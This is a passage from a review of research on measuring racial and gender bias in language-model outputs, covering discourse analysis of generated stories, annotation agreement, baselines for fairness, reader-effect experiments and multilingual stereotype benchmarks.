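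*Yet another algorithmic bias* (Bonil, Hashiguti and colleagues, 2025) applied discourse analysis to 82 short stories. The work grew out of an earlier experiment inspired by pupils' use of chatbots at school. The researchers had ChatGPT write a story about a bank robbery, then asked what the characters might look like. It described three men with dark or tanned skin and a light-skinned woman whose appearance would "contrast with criminal activity".

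For the main study, Bonil and colleagues used one prompt in Portuguese and English: "Write a short story about a black/white woman". They entered it through ordinary chat websites, as a pupil or teacher would. Llama 3 produced 14 of the stories, the Brazilian model Sabiá 30 and OpenAI's GPT models 38. Of these 82 stories, 48 were in Portuguese and 34 in English. Bonil and colleagues count seven models, although one is GPT-4o used with Canvas, an editing window.

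#### Five layers of reading

The analysis had five layers. An analyst first read all the stories and noted initial impressions, then extracted *discursive sequences*, passages that seemed to express a recurring theme. Third, the analyst compared these passages across stories, models and languages, and fourth, condensed them into a few reference passages, each representing one theme. Finally, the analyst related the themes to history and to inequalities of power.

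In one extracted passage, written by GPT-4, a woman realises that she is "writing her own story of struggle and resistance", which she will one day tell her children and grandchildren. The analyst read it as presenting her as a role model whose life has to inspire others. This and similar passages supported the theme of inspiration.

#### What the stories had in common

| | Black women | White women |
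|---|---|---|
| Main themes | Ancestry, inspiration, resilience | Self-discovery, new beginnings, belonging |
| Typical plot | She faces racism or hardship and becomes an example to her community | She leaves a tiring job or city and finds herself through art or nature |
| Example | Ana has inherited her strength from ancestors who faced slavery | Emily gives up office work, studies art and sells her paintings |
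| Role of a grandmother | Amara feels hers beside her and speaks for past and future generations | Eleanor remembers the love that hers kept hidden |

*The contrast that Bonil and colleagues found, with examples from the stories.*

Amara's grandmother connects her with a people and its history, while Eleanor's grandmother has a private romance. Counting mentions of family would not reveal this difference. Bonil and colleagues conclude that the stories let white women break with their past and start again, but tied Black women to a continuing struggle.

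They accept that both kinds of story may match real women's lives and don't object to either in itself, but they worry about how regularly models produce them. If nearly all the stories models write about Black women are about struggle, readers will seldom encounter a Black woman who is rich, powerful or just bored at work.

Language and model also affected the stories. In English, GPT-4o often placed Black women in Africa, particularly Nigeria or the coast, and gave them African names. Its Portuguese stories linked Black women to Africa less explicitly. Sabiá included more Brazilian settings in both languages.

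#### A disputed presupposition

In one of Sabiá's stories, a group of "arrogant and prejudiced" white people insult Ana and throw stones at her, believing that "their racial superiority" gives them the right. Bonil and colleagues argue that this wording supports the idea of racial superiority, and that the model should at least have called the superiority "supposed".

The grammar partly supports them. "Their racial superiority" takes the superiority for granted, just as "her modest background" takes Maria's background for granted. But the phrase follows "believing that", and readers usually attribute an assumption there to the believer. A historian who writes "The king believed that his divine right let him raise taxes" isn't committed to divine right. The narrator also condemns the attackers and admires Ana's courage. Adding "supposed" would make the sentence safer, but most readers would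 probably attribute the racism to the attackers without it.

#### Superficial rewrites

Bonil and colleagues then prompted the model to check a text for bias and remove any it found. In a story about Amina, who returns to her fishing village, GPT-4o flagged a breeze from the Atlantic because the detail might exclude readers who didn't know that coast. It also flagged the contrast between a "bustling city" and "dusty roads" because this might imply that cities are better.

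The revised passage omitted the dusty roads and replaced Lagos with "the city". GPT-4o then found a new problem in the phrase "beyond reach from her small village". Throughout, it kept the sentence in which Amina wants to show her younger cousins and the village girls that the world has room for their ambitions, which expresses the role-model theme the researchers had criticised. The edit therefore made the story vaguer without changing the pattern.

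The published examples all come from GPT-4o, and apparently from this one story, so they are weak evidence about the other models. The task was also hard, because a story about a woman who wants to inspire her cousins is unobjectionable by itself, and the pattern shows only when the story is compared with others. A fairer test would give the model a set of stories about Black women and a set about white women and ask how they differ.

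### Can others repeat the reading?

The corpus is small for so many comparisons. Seven systems, two languages and two racial labels make 28 combinations, averaging just under three stories each. The stories are unevenly divided between models, and Bonil and colleagues don't report how many are about Black women and how many are about white women. They write that ancestry appears in "almost all" stories about Black women but give no count.

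Another reader might also select or interpret the passages differently. The researchers define a discursive sequence as longer than a sentence, yet one of their examples is a four-word chat title, "Black Woman Inspires Hope". They associate Amina's ambitions with inspiring others, but she left her village at eighteen to pursue a new future in Lagos. That could equally count as a new beginning, the theme they assign to white women.

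Bonil and colleagues regard differences between analysts' readings as a normal feature of interpretive research. They argue that the validity of a conclusion depends on whether it is plausible and coherent in context. They add that exact repetition is a poor standard for research on language because social settings change. A team of linguists and computer scientists discussed the readings, and people other than the main analyst checked them, to guard against one person's idiosyncrasies. Bonil and colleagues also present their findings as specific to the stories they studied, not as universal conclusions about language models.

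This is a good defence of their interpretations. Counting could not establish what it means that Amara speaks for generations and Eleanor keeps a letter, and a reader can judge the explanation against the quoted passages. The defence works less well for claims about frequency, such as "almost all", "most" and "rarely". Two people could check these by reading the 82 stories with names and racial labels hidden, recording whether the heroine draws strength from her ancestors, and comparing their answers. Changing social settings are also less of an obstacle here than in research on people, because anyone can send the same prompt to the same model again until its developer retires it.

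The general contrast is more credible because word comparisons of GPT-4's self-portraits also linked Black women with resilience, using different prompts and a method that didn't depend on a reader's choice of passages. The more specific contrast, between starting over and continuing a struggle, depends much more on the close reading.

### Turning implications into data

To compare thousands of texts, researchers have to turn such readings into labels that several people, or a program, can apply consistently.

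#### Writing down what a sentence implies

In *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) asked people to write out what a post implies. Their leading example is "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". Most listeners infer from this that women are less qualified. A *frame* records whether a post is offensive, whether its author meant to offend, which group it concerns and what it implies about that group. It also records whether the author seems to belong to the group, since a joke about one's own community can have a different effect.

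Three crowdworkers labelled each of 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. They agreed on offensiveness in 76% of comparisons, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Workers called about 45% of the posts offensive. Two people giving random answers at that rate would disagree about 49% of the time. The workers disagreed 24% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.24/0.49, or about 0.51. Workers agreed 94% of the time on whether the author belonged to the group, but alpha was only 0.17 because nearly every answer was "no".

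The frames are better suited to insults than to condescension. Workers answered the question about groups only if they had marked a post as potentially offensive. A worker who saw "surprisingly articulate" as a compliment would not have written down what it implied about Maria. Only 2,011 of the posts came from a collection of microaggressions, the small everyday slights that such remarks resemble. The workers were also 82% White and 4% Black, and this could affect which remarks they noticed.

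Even a written implication can be wrong. In one post, the writer complains about all-female casts and adds that they never noticed the hundreds of films without women. One of the implications recorded for this post is that women can't play leading roles. But the post can be read at least as easily as a joke mocking people who hold that double standard.

Sap and colleagues trained two early OpenAI models, GPT and GPT-2, to fill in the frames. The models recognised offensive posts fairly well but struggled to state what the posts implied, and often produced a general stereotype about the group instead. Both models are far behind current ones, so the result is weak evidence of what a model could do today.

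#### Coding with Appraisal theory

Fixed categories are easier to count than free-text implications, but people don't necessarily apply them consistently. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students labelled sentences from 22 TED talks as Affect, Judgement or Appreciation, with two students working on each talk. For Judgement, which covers evaluations of people, agreement (alpha) ranged from −0.04 to 0.42 across subjects. The lowest value means the students agreed slightly less often than chance would predict.

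Inexperience explains part of the disagreement. Most of the students were native speakers of German and none of English, and they didn't discuss their disagreements in pairs. But the instructions also contributed. The researchers' own example, "Despite everything, she stood tall and smiled", states a feeling and implies a judgement about her strength. Students had to label the overall meaning of a sentence, without marking which evaluations were explicit and which were implied. Two careful readers could therefore choose different labels, one for the stated feeling and the other for the implied judgement. Imamovic and colleagues recommend that future guidelines specify which kind of evaluation to look for.

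#### Language models as coders

Language models can apply the same categories much faster. Gao and Feng ran a small version of Llama 2 on a personal computer and had it label 40,000 expressions about China from a Hong Kong newspaper. They compared 915 of its labels with those two researchers had assigned independently, with a third settling disagreements. A label counted as correct only if it matched both the kind of attitude and whether it was positive or negative.

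Overall, 81% of the attitudes the model reported were correct (*precision*), and it found 80% of the attitudes the researchers had marked (*recall*). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.80. For Capacity, however, recall was only 0.68, so the model missed about a third of the statements about how capable someone was. Gao and Feng explain that writers often convey ability by describing what a person did, without an adjective such as "skilful". The low recall for Capacity is a serious weakness for research on bias, where a central question is whether a model credits one group with less ability than another.

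The model did detect some irony. It labelled a passage that called an official's conduct with a mistress "ingenious" as a negative judgement of his ethics. In other cases, it may have relied on a single word. When a passage called a politician's low vote "a normal phenomenon", the model labelled it as positive Normality, and Gao and Feng present this as a success. But Normality concerns how special a person is, and the passage only calls an election result unsurprising.

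In the study of TED talks, Imamovic and colleagues fine-tuned a newer model, which reached an F1 score of 0.77 against the judgments of one trained linguist. A high score therefore shows that a model can imitate that linguist, but a second expert might have disagreed with both. Gillings and colleagues report mixed results for models in other kinds of discourse analysis. In tests published in 2024, ChatGPT sorted isolated keywords reasonably well but interpreted words in context poorly, and it gave different results when a command was repeated. GPT-4 came close to a human coder when identifying the parts of an apology, which follow more regular patterns.

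*Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* derives its labels from Beukeboom and Burgers' framework. A large language model looks for linguistic signs of a stereotype, and the researchers combine these into a measure of how strongly a sentence indicates one. A reader can more easily check whether a sentence makes a generic claim than whether it is "biased".

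A model used as a coder may also have the same biases as the model that wrote the text. If both associate Maria's name with poor English, the coder could fail to flag "surprisingly" in a comment on her English. Swapping the names could expose this, just as swapping the group word can test a regard classifier. Name swaps would not reveal that a coder misses condescension towards everyone, so people would still need to label a sample independently.

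If a coder labelled the sentence about Maria only as positive Capacity, for "articulate", the coding would record a compliment and lose the most important information. Separate entries could record the explicit praise, the implied expectation, the words that signal it and the group it concerns. Coders would probably agree most about the praise and the word "despite", and least about whether the surprise has anything to do with Maria being Hispanic. Reporting agreement for each entry would show how much of a finding depends on that last judgment.

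## When a difference in wording shows that a group is ranked lower

Suppose that a model calls Daniel "surprisingly articulate" in 60 of 1,000 profiles when the prompt says he is Mexican American, and in 10 of 1,000 when it says he is white. The conclusion that the model ranks Mexican Americans lower depends on five premises:

1. The texts differ when only the group cue differs.
2. The difference survives new samples, other prompt wordings and corrections for the number of tests.
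3. It concerns the group's standing, not merely the topic.
4. No suitable baseline justifies it.
5. Readers take the lower ranking from the text.

How much evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. Showing that the model's text changes with Daniel's ethnicity requires no evidence about readers. Calling the change unfair requires a baseline, because an accurate set of stories could still give one group lower-ranked jobs. Claiming that the profiles lower people's opinion of Mexican Americans requires studying people.

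### What "bias" refers to

Many studies don't make clear which of these claims they are making. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 16% gave only a vague reason for concern or none, and that 32% had no apparent ethical motive, often focusing on accuracy instead. The papers also used "racial bias" both for systems that associated Black people's names with unpleasant words and for filters that rated tweets in African American English as more offensive. Such filters harm the people who write the tweets rather than the people described in them.

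The papers' methods often didn't match their motives either. Thirty papers gave the unfair distribution of things such as jobs or credit as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Others studied stereotypes and assumed these would later distort CV screening.

A model could write condescending profiles of a group and still favour its members when asked whom to hire. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) altered real job applications so that they differed only in details signalling race or gender, and found that models generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones.

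Blodgett and colleagues recommend that researchers state which behaviour is harmful, how, to whom and why. They also want researchers to draw on studies of language and social hierarchy, to work with the communities affected, and to treat a demeaning portrayal as a harm in itself, whether or not anyone loses a job because of it.

A study can report a difference between groups without first settling ethical questions, since a count of roofers is correct or incorrect regardless of anyone's ethical views. But if the study calls that difference a bias, it should explain why.

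Dev and colleagues responded more constructively by matching 43 existing measures to five harms: stereotyping, disparagement, dehumanisation, erasure and worse service for some groups. They accept that others might match them differently, so their scheme makes disagreements easier to see but doesn't settle them. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models*, Gupta, Venkit and colleagues (2023) reviewed 273 papers and drew up 13 questions for future studies, including how a measure relates to effects on users. But they still define bias as a difference in a model's performance across social groups, which doesn't explain when a difference is wrong.

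### Does only the group cue differ?

Matched prompts are supposed to differ only in the group they name, but it is easy to introduce other small differences. Guidetti and Ryan (2026), in *From Minds to Models*, asked three older ChatGPT models 14 questions, each in versions for eight racial categories. Of the eight versions of a question about a successful entrepreneur, only the one about an Asian entrepreneur misspells "entrepreneur". The comparison prompts, which named no race, also asked where the person or custom came from, and that extra question could explain a difference between their answers and the others.

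The misspelling probably made little difference, but the comparison prompts could matter more, because asking about someone's origins invites the model to discuss them.

Daniel's prompts meet this premise because only the label changes. Cue comparisons by Tonneau and colleagues suggest that a name or dialect often wouldn't have the same effect as the label.

### Does the difference survive?

Chance can't plausibly explain the gap of 5 percentage points in Daniel's profiles, because the typical chance error with 1,000 profiles per group is about 0.8 points. With 100 profiles per group, the same rates would mean six uses against one, which is weak evidence even if the researcher chose the phrase in advance. It would be almost no evidence if the researcher had searched 500 phrases for the largest gap. Very large samples, by contrast, can reveal consistent differences that are too small to matter,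 such as Törnberg's name effects of about one point.

Rewording the prompt can also change the result. An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, had models write emails telling named applicants whether they had got a job. Overall, men with White names had the highest acceptance rate and men with Hispanic names the lowest. But the ranking of the groups varied with the wording of the request, and the researchers suggest that the models' sensitivity to race may be idiosyncratic.

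In *Contextual StereoSet*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how often 13 models selected a stereotype when the prompt mentioned different places, times or audiences. Setting the scene in 1990 rather than 2030 raised the rate in every model tested on this contrast. Presenting the exchange as gossip raised it in five of six models, and an observer from outside the group shifted it by up to 13 percentage points.

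Such results limit the claim that a model is biased, but they don't show that the bias is unreal. A model that stereotypes people only when writing gossip still stereotypes them, and users do ask for gossip. Basu and Chakraborty propose asking under what conditions bias appears, instead of whether a model is biased.

#### Tests that don't predict real use

Changing the task is a harder test than changing the wording. Lum and colleagues criticise "trick tests", their term for contrived questions designed to bring out bias. They point out that hardly any user would tell a model almost nothing about a girl and a boy and ask it to guess which is better at maths. They want evaluations based on realistic uses with identifiable effects.

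In their Llama 2 results, the middle of the three model sizes was the least biased on all three short tests. The researchers then applied three measures to bedtime stories, user sketches and English exercises, which makes nine comparisons. The middle model was the least biased in two of them, while a model picked at random would be the least biased in three on average.

One reply to this criticism is that the longer tasks predicted one another poorly too, so realism alone doesn't make a test general. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not base their prompts on a systematic review of real requests. A short test can still show that an association exists, even if it can't show which model will write the fairest stories. The criticism is strongest against using one benchmark score to choose a model for an unrelated purpose.

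Newer benchmarks address part of the objection. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) scores the answers users would read, including those in longer conversations, instead of comparing the probabilities of biased and unbiased text. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes how to generate realistic open-ended questions. These tests look more like ordinary use, but someone who plans to generate children's stories would still need to test the stories a model writes.

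### Is it about standing or only the topic?

Guidetti and Ryan tested whether ChatGPT's free text was more positive about some racial groups than others. They sent each prompt once to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which gave 378 answers, 42 for each condition. They used a Microsoft tool to score the sentiment of each answer from −1 to 1.

| Group in the prompt | Average sentiment |
|---|---|
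| European | 0.60 |
| Asian | 0.54 |
| Indigenous American | 0.51 |
| Native American | 0.48 |
| African American | 0.45 |
| Latino | 0.39 |
| No group named | 0.35 |
| Indigenous Australian | 0.28 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.27 |

*Results for the three models combined, from Guidetti and Ryan.*

The racial condition accounted for about 4% of the variation in the scores, with a p-value of 0.042, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Because the scores were far from a bell curve, the researchers repeated the analysis after a *rank transformation*, which replaces each score with its position from lowest to highest. The p-value rose to 0.145, so the effect was no longer statistically significant. No two groups differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons.

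The gap between European and Indigenous Australian answers had an uncorrected p-value of 0.005, but the researchers picked that pair from 36 possible pairs after seeing the data. A simple correction for this multiplies the p-value by 36, which gives 0.18.

The groups may still have been treated differently even though the result lost significance. The estimated effect fell only from 4.4% to 3.4% of the variation, so the two analyses differ mainly in whether chance could explain an effect of about that size. The analysis also didn't account for the use of the same 14 questions in every condition, and it is hard to predict whether doing so would strengthen or weaken the result. Asking each question ten or more times would help separate a real difference from the randomness of sampling.

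The main problem is that sentiment scores mix a text's topic with its attitude toward the person, and more data would not solve this. An answer about a notable Indigenous Australian may mention dispossession, and one about a Middle Eastern leader may mention war. Those words lower the score even if the text is admiring. Guidetti and Ryan therefore conclude that their results can't show that ChatGPT evaluates racial groups differently. Their caution is supported by the answers to prompts that named no group. These scored lower than answers about African Americans, but few people would infer that the models rank people of unspecified race lower.

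Researchers could ask only about subjects unlikely to involve painful history, or record which answers mention injustice and compare those separately. Either method could hide a pattern in the model's choice of topics, such as mentioning hardship for every Black scientist and no White one. This pattern may be a stereotype, but it doesn't by itself mean the group is ranked lower.

A simple check is to keep the topic and change the wording. Here are two invented sentences:

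> Ruth's family lost their land, and she became a leading botanist.

> Although Ruth's family lost their land, she was capable of serious work in botany.

Both mention dispossession, and a sentiment program might score them similarly, but only the second suggests that people with her history tend to be less capable. "Surprisingly articulate" passes the same check, since a writer could describe how Daniel speaks without expressing surprise.

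### Which baseline could justify the difference?

#### Labour statistics

The best argument for using labour statistics is that some texts, such as profiles of a company's simulated customers, are supposed to describe the world. Gupta and colleagues draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to argue that some learned expectations are useful. For example, someone who reads that a large mouse climbed over a small elephant pictures the right sizes without being told them.

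Kahneman's account of harmful bias, which concerns errors based on factors irrelevant to the task, also suggests a limit to the use of labour statistics. Ethnicity is relevant to a simulated census, but usually not to a two-sentence profile of an invented man. Labour statistics may also record the results of past discrimination. They cover only jobs, so they can't be used to decide how often a model should call somebody "surprisingly articulate".

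A description that is accurate about a group can also mislead about a person. Suppose that 4% of a city's Mexican American men and 1% of its white men are roofers. Roofers are four times as common among the Mexican American men, but anyone who guesses that a particular Mexican American man is a roofer will be wrong 96% of the time. Information about the man himself is usually far more useful. If he trained as an architect, knowing the share of roofers in his ethnic group barely helps in guessing his job.

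Dev and colleagues describe a related danger, that associations can hide the real variety within a group. The United States has fewer female surgeons than male ones, but it still has many. A model that always made surgeons male because most of them are would leave all these women out. This suggests a more modest standard than equal representation in every job, which is that a model should not leave a group out of a job entirely.

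#### Reflection and exaggeration

Suppose 4% of Mexican American men and 1% of white men in a city are roofers. A model that makes its characters roofers at those rates *reflects* the city. If it makes 12% and 1% of them roofers, it *exaggerates* the difference. Exaggeration is a factual error, so someone who thinks stories should mirror society has as much reason to object as someone who wants equal treatment. Van der Linden and colleagues found slopes above 1 for Hispanic workers, which is evidence of exaggeration.

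Objecting to text that reflects the actual distribution of jobs between groups requires a further argument about what the text is for. A critic might say that a children's story should not teach today's inequalities as if they were natural. That may be right, but labour figures, however accurate, can neither establish nor refute it.

#### Equal shares

The case for equal treatment is strongest when the request gives no reason to treat people differently. For example, a parent who asks for a bedtime story about a child who becomes an engineer isn't asking for a character who matches the demographics of engineers. Lum and colleagues argue that bedtime stories can shape what a child thinks is possible.

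"Equal" can mean that the same percentage of each group holds a job, or that each group holds the same number of those jobs. Suppose a set of stories has 100 white characters and 20 Mexican American ones. If 5% of each group are roofers, there are five white roofers and one Mexican American roofer. If each group instead had three of the six roofing jobs, 3% of the white characters and 15% of the Mexican American characters would be roofers. Splitting the jobs equally would then create the association between Mexican Americans and roofing that the researcher wanted to avoid.

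The formula matters as well. Lum and colleagues measure how far a model's characters are from an even split between men and women in two ways:

skew = (1/*n*) Σ (*m* − *f*)

neutrality = (1/*n*) Σ |*m* − *f*|

For each of *n* occupations, *m* is the share of texts about men and *f* the share about women. If a model makes every engineer a man and every nurse a woman, *m* − *f* is +1 for engineers and −1 for nurses. Skew is 0 because these differences cancel out, while neutrality is 1, its worst value. An even split gets the best score on both measures, whatever the real workforce looks like.

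#### Human-written text

Human-written text is the best baseline for testing whether a model adds something of its own. Bian and colleagues' figures show that books greatly over-represent professionals, and comparing a model's stories with human stories removes such effects of genre. The same comparison works for wording, because a researcher can count how often human writers call Mexican American and white characters "surprisingly articulate".

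Matching human writers would show that the model reproduces a human pattern without making it worse. The model could still be biased, because human writers have prejudices too. The result also depends on which writers the researcher chooses for the comparison.

People and language models may also stereotype to the same degree but in different ways, which a single total would not show. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) examined stereotypes about how different groups see things. In people, these can arise from simplified ideas about what others believe rather than from real differences in perception. The study found that such beliefs led to qualitatively different stereotypes in people and in language models.

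Researchers should choose the baseline according to the purpose of the text, before they see the results. None of the three baselines does much to justify the surprise in Daniel's case. Even if a survey found that one group used more formal English than another, the prompt contains no information about how he speaks, so the surprise would be based only on his ethnicity.

### Do readers take the lower ranking from the text?

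Few experiments directly test what readers learn about race from a model's stories. Most of the relevant ones concern gender, images or sentences written by people, so they offer only indirect evidence.

#### A compliment that implies a ranking

The clearest evidence that readers infer an unstated ranking comes from Chestnut and Markman's *Girls Are as Good as Boys at Math* (2018). They showed American adults a summary of research that had found no gender gap in maths, varying only how it expressed equality. Participants then said which sex was naturally better at maths or which had to work harder at it. A comparison group answered without reading anything.

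| Wording | Favoured boys |
|---|---|
| No summary | 67% |
| "Girls do as well as boys at math" | 71% |
| "Boys do as well as girls at math" | 32% |
| "Girls and boys do equally well at math" | 52% |
| "Boys and girls do equally well at math" | 53% |

*Share of 128 people per condition who thought that boys had more natural ability or needed less effort, from Chestnut and Markman.*

The sex named after "as well as" serves as the standard, and readers seem to assume that the standard has the natural talent. Stanford News (2018) reported that the well-meant sentence can perpetuate the stereotype. "Perpetuate" is accurate because 71% is not significantly higher than 67%. The sentence did not weaken a belief that people already held, while the neutral wordings did.

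In another experiment, people asked directly whether such sentences favoured either sex said no. Raters could call a sentence unbiased and still come to believe the ranking it implies, so researchers who use human ratings to detect implied inferiority need to ask what readers believe about the group after reading the sentence.

Surprise may work similarly. *When Success Is Surprising* found that children use other people's surprise to judge how competent someone is. The researchers suggest that someone who looks surprised when a girl does well in maths could pass on a bias without saying anything negative. They did not test stereotypes about groups, but their suggestion closely fits the phrase "surprisingly articulate".

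An analyst can find a real but subtle difference in wording that has no effect on most of the audience. *A Preliminary Investigation into Effects of Linguistic Abstraction* examined how abstractly speakers described women and men, and found that abstractness had no independent effect on what listeners inferred from the stories.

#### Descriptions written by a model

In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) tested text from a language model. Across four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of young White men and women and chose traits that fitted their first impressions. At first, they were slightly more likely to choose stereotypically male traits for men and stereotypically female traits for women.

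In two of the experiments, GPT-3.5 then wrote a description of about 30 words for each new face, using traits the researchers had specified. Stereotypical descriptions strengthened the participants' initial bias, and counter-stereotypical ones reversed it. Descriptions based on neutral traits removed the bias in one experiment but not in the other.

This shows that a model's description can change how people judge the person described. It is weaker evidence of what people believe about groups. Participants thought an AI had analysed each face, so those who chose "assertive" for a man the AI had just called assertive may simply have trusted it. The descriptions were also deliberately one-sided, and everyday output is usually less extreme.

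People can trust a biased system. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with simulated AI advice that favoured some races. They followed the advice up to 90% of the time. This finding may not apply to stories, because readers of a story draw their own conclusions and are not given a recommendation to follow.

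#### Changed beliefs and hurt feelings

Stereotypes can also hurt people without changing anyone's mind. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) distinguish *pragmatic harm*, a measurable change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, from *experiential harm*, such as feeling upset or ashamed. They showed 600 people image-search results with errors, such as photographs of women wrongly labelled as containing an oven. The stereotypical errors caused no detectable pragmatic harm compared with errors that broke a stereotype or were unrelated to one.

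In a separate study of 100 people, women rated stereotypical errors about one point more harmful than neutral ones on a 0-to-9 scale. The difference among men was small enough to be due to chance. One short exposure may be too little to change beliefs formed over a lifetime, so Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest long-term studies.

Reported hurt isn't a perfect guide either. In a larger study, men were particularly bothered when the system wrongly labelled a man's photograph with an item such as lipstick. The researchers suspect some of this reaction reflected prejudice, which a developer would not want to accommodate.

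Researchers can't simply rely on their own intuitions instead. Participants in the same project judged 80 everyday objects, and only 13 were seen as gender stereotypes by more than half of those asked. Nobody saw keyboards that way, although earlier researchers had treated a link between men and keyboards as an example of a stereotype.

#### Evidence about race

The available evidence on race is mostly about what people say they think. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) reports tests of AI companions designed to seem Asian, White or of another race, and interviews with people who use such companions. Submissiveness in Asian characters was the most consistent stereotype, and White characters varied the most. Users liked companions with a racial identity for a sense of belonging and for an outsider's perspective. The interviews can't show whether the characters changed anyone's view of real people.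 The harm ratings that Le Jeune and colleagues collected can't show this either, because the raters judged abstract statements of association rather than stories.

Existing designs could be adapted to fill this gap. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) compared the beliefs of people who had seen predictive-text suggestions with those of a control group. But everyone in the first group saw a mixture of stereotypical and counter-stereotypical suggestions, whose effects might cancel out. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* asked 100 people to choose the person most likely to be a financial manager from a set of portraits, before and after they saw either AI-generated images or abstract patterns.

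A version for text could randomly assign readers to read either ten ordinary profiles of Mexican American men or the same profiles with the concessions and expressions of surprise removed. Readers would then estimate the education and ability of a Mexican American man not mentioned in the profiles. If the first group gave him lower estimates, the wording would have affected how they saw more than just the men in the profiles.

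## How the framing varies between models, languages and prompts

Wording that readers react strongly to in one model's profiles of Mexican American men might not appear in another model's. It might also disappear when the user writes in Spanish or asks for a different kind of text. A claim about language models in general therefore needs evidence from several models, languages and prompts.

### Characters in stories from 23 models

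Le Jeune and colleagues designed *StereoTales* to provide such evidence. Each prompt asked for a short story and specified a situation, such as going to a job interview, and one characteristic of the main character, such as religion, income level or type of job. The prompt left the rest of the character to the model. Combining 79 characteristics with 36 situations gave 2,844 prompts. Native speakers translated the material by hand from English into French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Ukrainian, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Each of the 23 models answered every prompt once in every language, producing about 650,000 stories of roughly 200 words.

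Three language models then extracted the character's age, religion, job and 16 other attributes from each story. The researchers checked some of the English and French records by hand and found few invented details, but extraction may have been harder in the other languages.

Next, the researchers looked for characteristics that occurred together unusually often. They counted an association only if a characteristic was at least twice as common in one group of characters as among all characters (a lift of at least 2) and the association was still statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

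This threshold works better for rare characteristics than for common ones. If 55% of a model's characters were women, even a job held only by women would have a lift of 1.8, which is too low for the study to count as a link.

The procedure found 1,580 associations, many of them harmless, such as the one between old age and retirement. To identify the harmful ones, the researchers recruited 247 people in the UK. Each person rated 50 associations on a five-point scale, so each association received about eight ratings. The researchers counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4, meaning the typical rater agreed that it reinforced a harmful stereotype.

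By this standard, every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Each model also produced about 200 harmless ones. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models.

| Characteristic in the prompt | Characteristic the models added | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | Job in the arts | 23 |
| Jewish | Job in finance | 12 |
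| High income | Jewish | 10 |
| Woman | Administrative job | 3 |

*Some of the harmful associations, from Le Jeune and colleagues.*

Most of the harmful associations involved jobs, education or income, but they did not always lower a group's status. For example, associating Jewish people with finance jobs would raise a character's prestige score, but it repeats an old stereotype about Jews and money. The study recorded the characters' attributes, not the wording of the stories, so it is much better evidence about occupational stereotyping than about evaluative framing.

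The raters all lived in the UK, and 90% of them were White. They may have missed stereotypes that are familiar only elsewhere, so Le Jeune and colleagues treat their counts as minimums, especially for languages other than English. This interpretation is reasonable but not certain, because people in other countries might consider some of the listed associations harmless. Most of the researchers work for Giskard, a company that tests AI systems and has a commercial interest in showing that models need testing. They released their stories and code, so others can check the results.

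The researchers found no detectable difference in the number of harmful associations between larger and smaller models. Models with higher Elo scores, which rank chatbots by how often people prefer their answers to a rival's, had slightly more harmful associations, but the correlation was weak.

#### Two kinds of fairness instruction

Le Jeune and colleagues also compared three versions of the story prompt. One had no instruction about fairness, another encouraged diverse and inclusive characters, and the third forbade stereotypical depictions. Forbidding stereotypes tended to reduce the number of harmful associations, while encouraging diversity had about the same result as giving no instruction.

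This may be because the models wrote one story at a time. A model can compare a single character with a familiar stereotype, but it can't make a single character diverse. Requests for balance may have had more effect in Dimgba and colleagues' tests because the models wrote stories in batches of 24.

### What changes with the language

Le Jeune and colleagues found that roughly half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages studied. Some associations appeared in all ten. For example, models linked administrative jobs with women and poverty with disability in every language. These shared associations are what we would expect if a model learned its stereotypes mostly from English text and repeated them in other languages.

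Small samples may explain part of this variety. Each model wrote only 36 stories about each characteristic in each language, so only strong associations could reach significance. Suppose a model had the same moderate bias in all ten languages, and the test had a 20% chance of detecting it in each. The test would detect the bias in about two languages, and the bias would seem specific to them.

However, chance does not explain the regional patterns well. The harmful associations in French, Italian and Dutch overlapped strongly, although Dutch belongs to a different language family from the other two. Those in Spanish and Portuguese overlapped less strongly, and the overlap may exist because stories in both languages were most often set in Latin America. English stories tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. Stories linked living in the countryside with being unable to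 read almost only in languages that the researchers associate with developing countries.

The groups that models stereotyped also changed with the language of the prompt, which tended to produce fewer harmful associations about the local majority and more about protected minorities there. Christians were an exception, with more harmful associations in the seven languages of mostly Christian societies than in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that in English the label "Christian" often leads models to describe a working-class Latin American immigrant, so stereotypes about immigrants become attached to Christians. Their method can detect this link but can't separate the effect of religion from that of class or origin.

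The number of harmful associations varied only modestly between languages and had no clear relationship with the amount of training text in each. A developer who tested a model only in English might therefore estimate this number fairly well but miss most of the particular stereotypes that an Italian or Hindi speaker would see.

### How much of the variation the model explains

Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, estimated how much a stereotype's strength depends on the model, the language and the type of stereotype. They tested nine versions of open-weight models, which anyone can download, in English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. They gave the models ready-made sentences and measured how probable each ending was, instead of having the models write text.

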